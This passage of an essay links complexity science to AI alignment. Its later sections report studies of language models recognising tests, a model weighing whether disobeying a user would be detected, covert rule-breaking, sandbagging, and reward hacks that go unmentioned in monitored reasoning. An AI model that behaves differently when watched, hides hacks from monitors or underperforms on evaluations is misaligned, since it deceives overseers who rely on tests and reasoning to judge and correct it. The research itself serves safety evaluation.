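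Acting early matters most when a problem grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means about 25 times as many infections. This applies to an AI risk only if someone has measured that the risk grows exponentially. Adaptive institutions are easier to justify, since forecasters have repeatedly misjudged the pace of AI progress. Thresholds are harder to justify because complexity science offers no formula for the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous, comparable to the one epidemiologists use to calculate a threshold from how many contacts people have. Regulators would have to get the number from elsewhere.

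A general warning about feedback loops correctly identified the one created by training models on AI-written text, but experiments were needed to find out when it does harm. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models deteriorate over several generations if each one trains mainly on the output of the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the deterioration largely stops if the original human text stays in the training data.

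### A dispute over methods

Alignment researchers have also argued about whether complexity science has any methods worth borrowing. In a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann made the case for the field to Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Habryka thought that methods unify a field more than its subject does, and he could not tell what complexity science's methods were.

One reader answered that good complexity science is simply the physicist's way of thinking applied to new subjects, with tools such as networks, renormalization and phase transitions, so nobody can separate the field's contribution from that of physics. This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but the reader concedes much of Habryka's point, and the answer is consistent with Li Vigni's finding that nearly all of the field's common methods came from elsewhere. Another reader suggested applying several methods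 to one problem in the same computer environment and comparing the answers, which would be a better way to settle the matter.

In 2024 Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, described a similar frustration. The standard complexity science textbook had seemed like a collection of unrelated subjects, and talk of the "edge of chaos" sounded mystical. He changed his mind after an interview with David Krakauer, who said that complexity science has to "theorize about theorizers". Physics would be much harder if particles could think, and organisms, markets and AI systems all contain parts that model the world around them. The seemingly unrelated subjects therefore share a question, though not yet a method, and some readers of Baker's post still found the field's answers thin.

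A commenter also doubted that thinking was what made such systems difficult. We can easily predict that an employee will quit if the salary stops, but not what eddies will form when two fluids meet. This is a good objection to treating thought as the source of all complexity. But thinking parts cause a problem that fluids do not, because they can change their behaviour in response to a prediction or a test.

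Brian Arthur studied this problem at the Santa Fe Institute in 1994. In his model, 100 people decide each week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. If everyone believes a forecast of a quiet night, everyone goes and the forecast is wrong. Arthur's simulated people switched between forecasting rules, as the traders in his artificial stock market did. Attendance fluctuated around 60, although no rule could stay reliable if everyone used it. A theory of agents that make their own forecasts can therefore predict their average behaviour, but rare exceptions may matter most for alignment.

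### Models that react to being measured

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

Recognizing a test can change what a model does. OpenAI published an example in which a user had told a model not to write code. In its written reasoning, the model considered writing code anyway and whether anyone could find out. It obeyed after concluding that the conversation would reveal the code. A test of that model would record good behaviour, but without monitoring the model might no longer have that reason to obey.

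A falling rate of bad behaviour is hard to interpret when models can recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will observe a rate of 1 per cent. If a later version recognizes 96 per cent, they will observe 0.2 per cent, even though the model behaves the same in real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered this problem in 2025, when special training reduced one model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The training also made models reason more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now includes a separate section on whether the model recognizes evaluations and deliberately underperforms on them.

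One response is to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, but training can distort the reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the same Google report. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

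Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who counted only the terms would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

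Even a penalty that ignores the content of a model's reasoning may affect that reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the researchers added a penalty on KL divergence, a standard way to keep a model close to its original behaviour. With the penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem, and they misbehaved less outside the task. A developer who checked only the reasoning and the wider behaviour could have concluded that the penalty had prevented the hacking.
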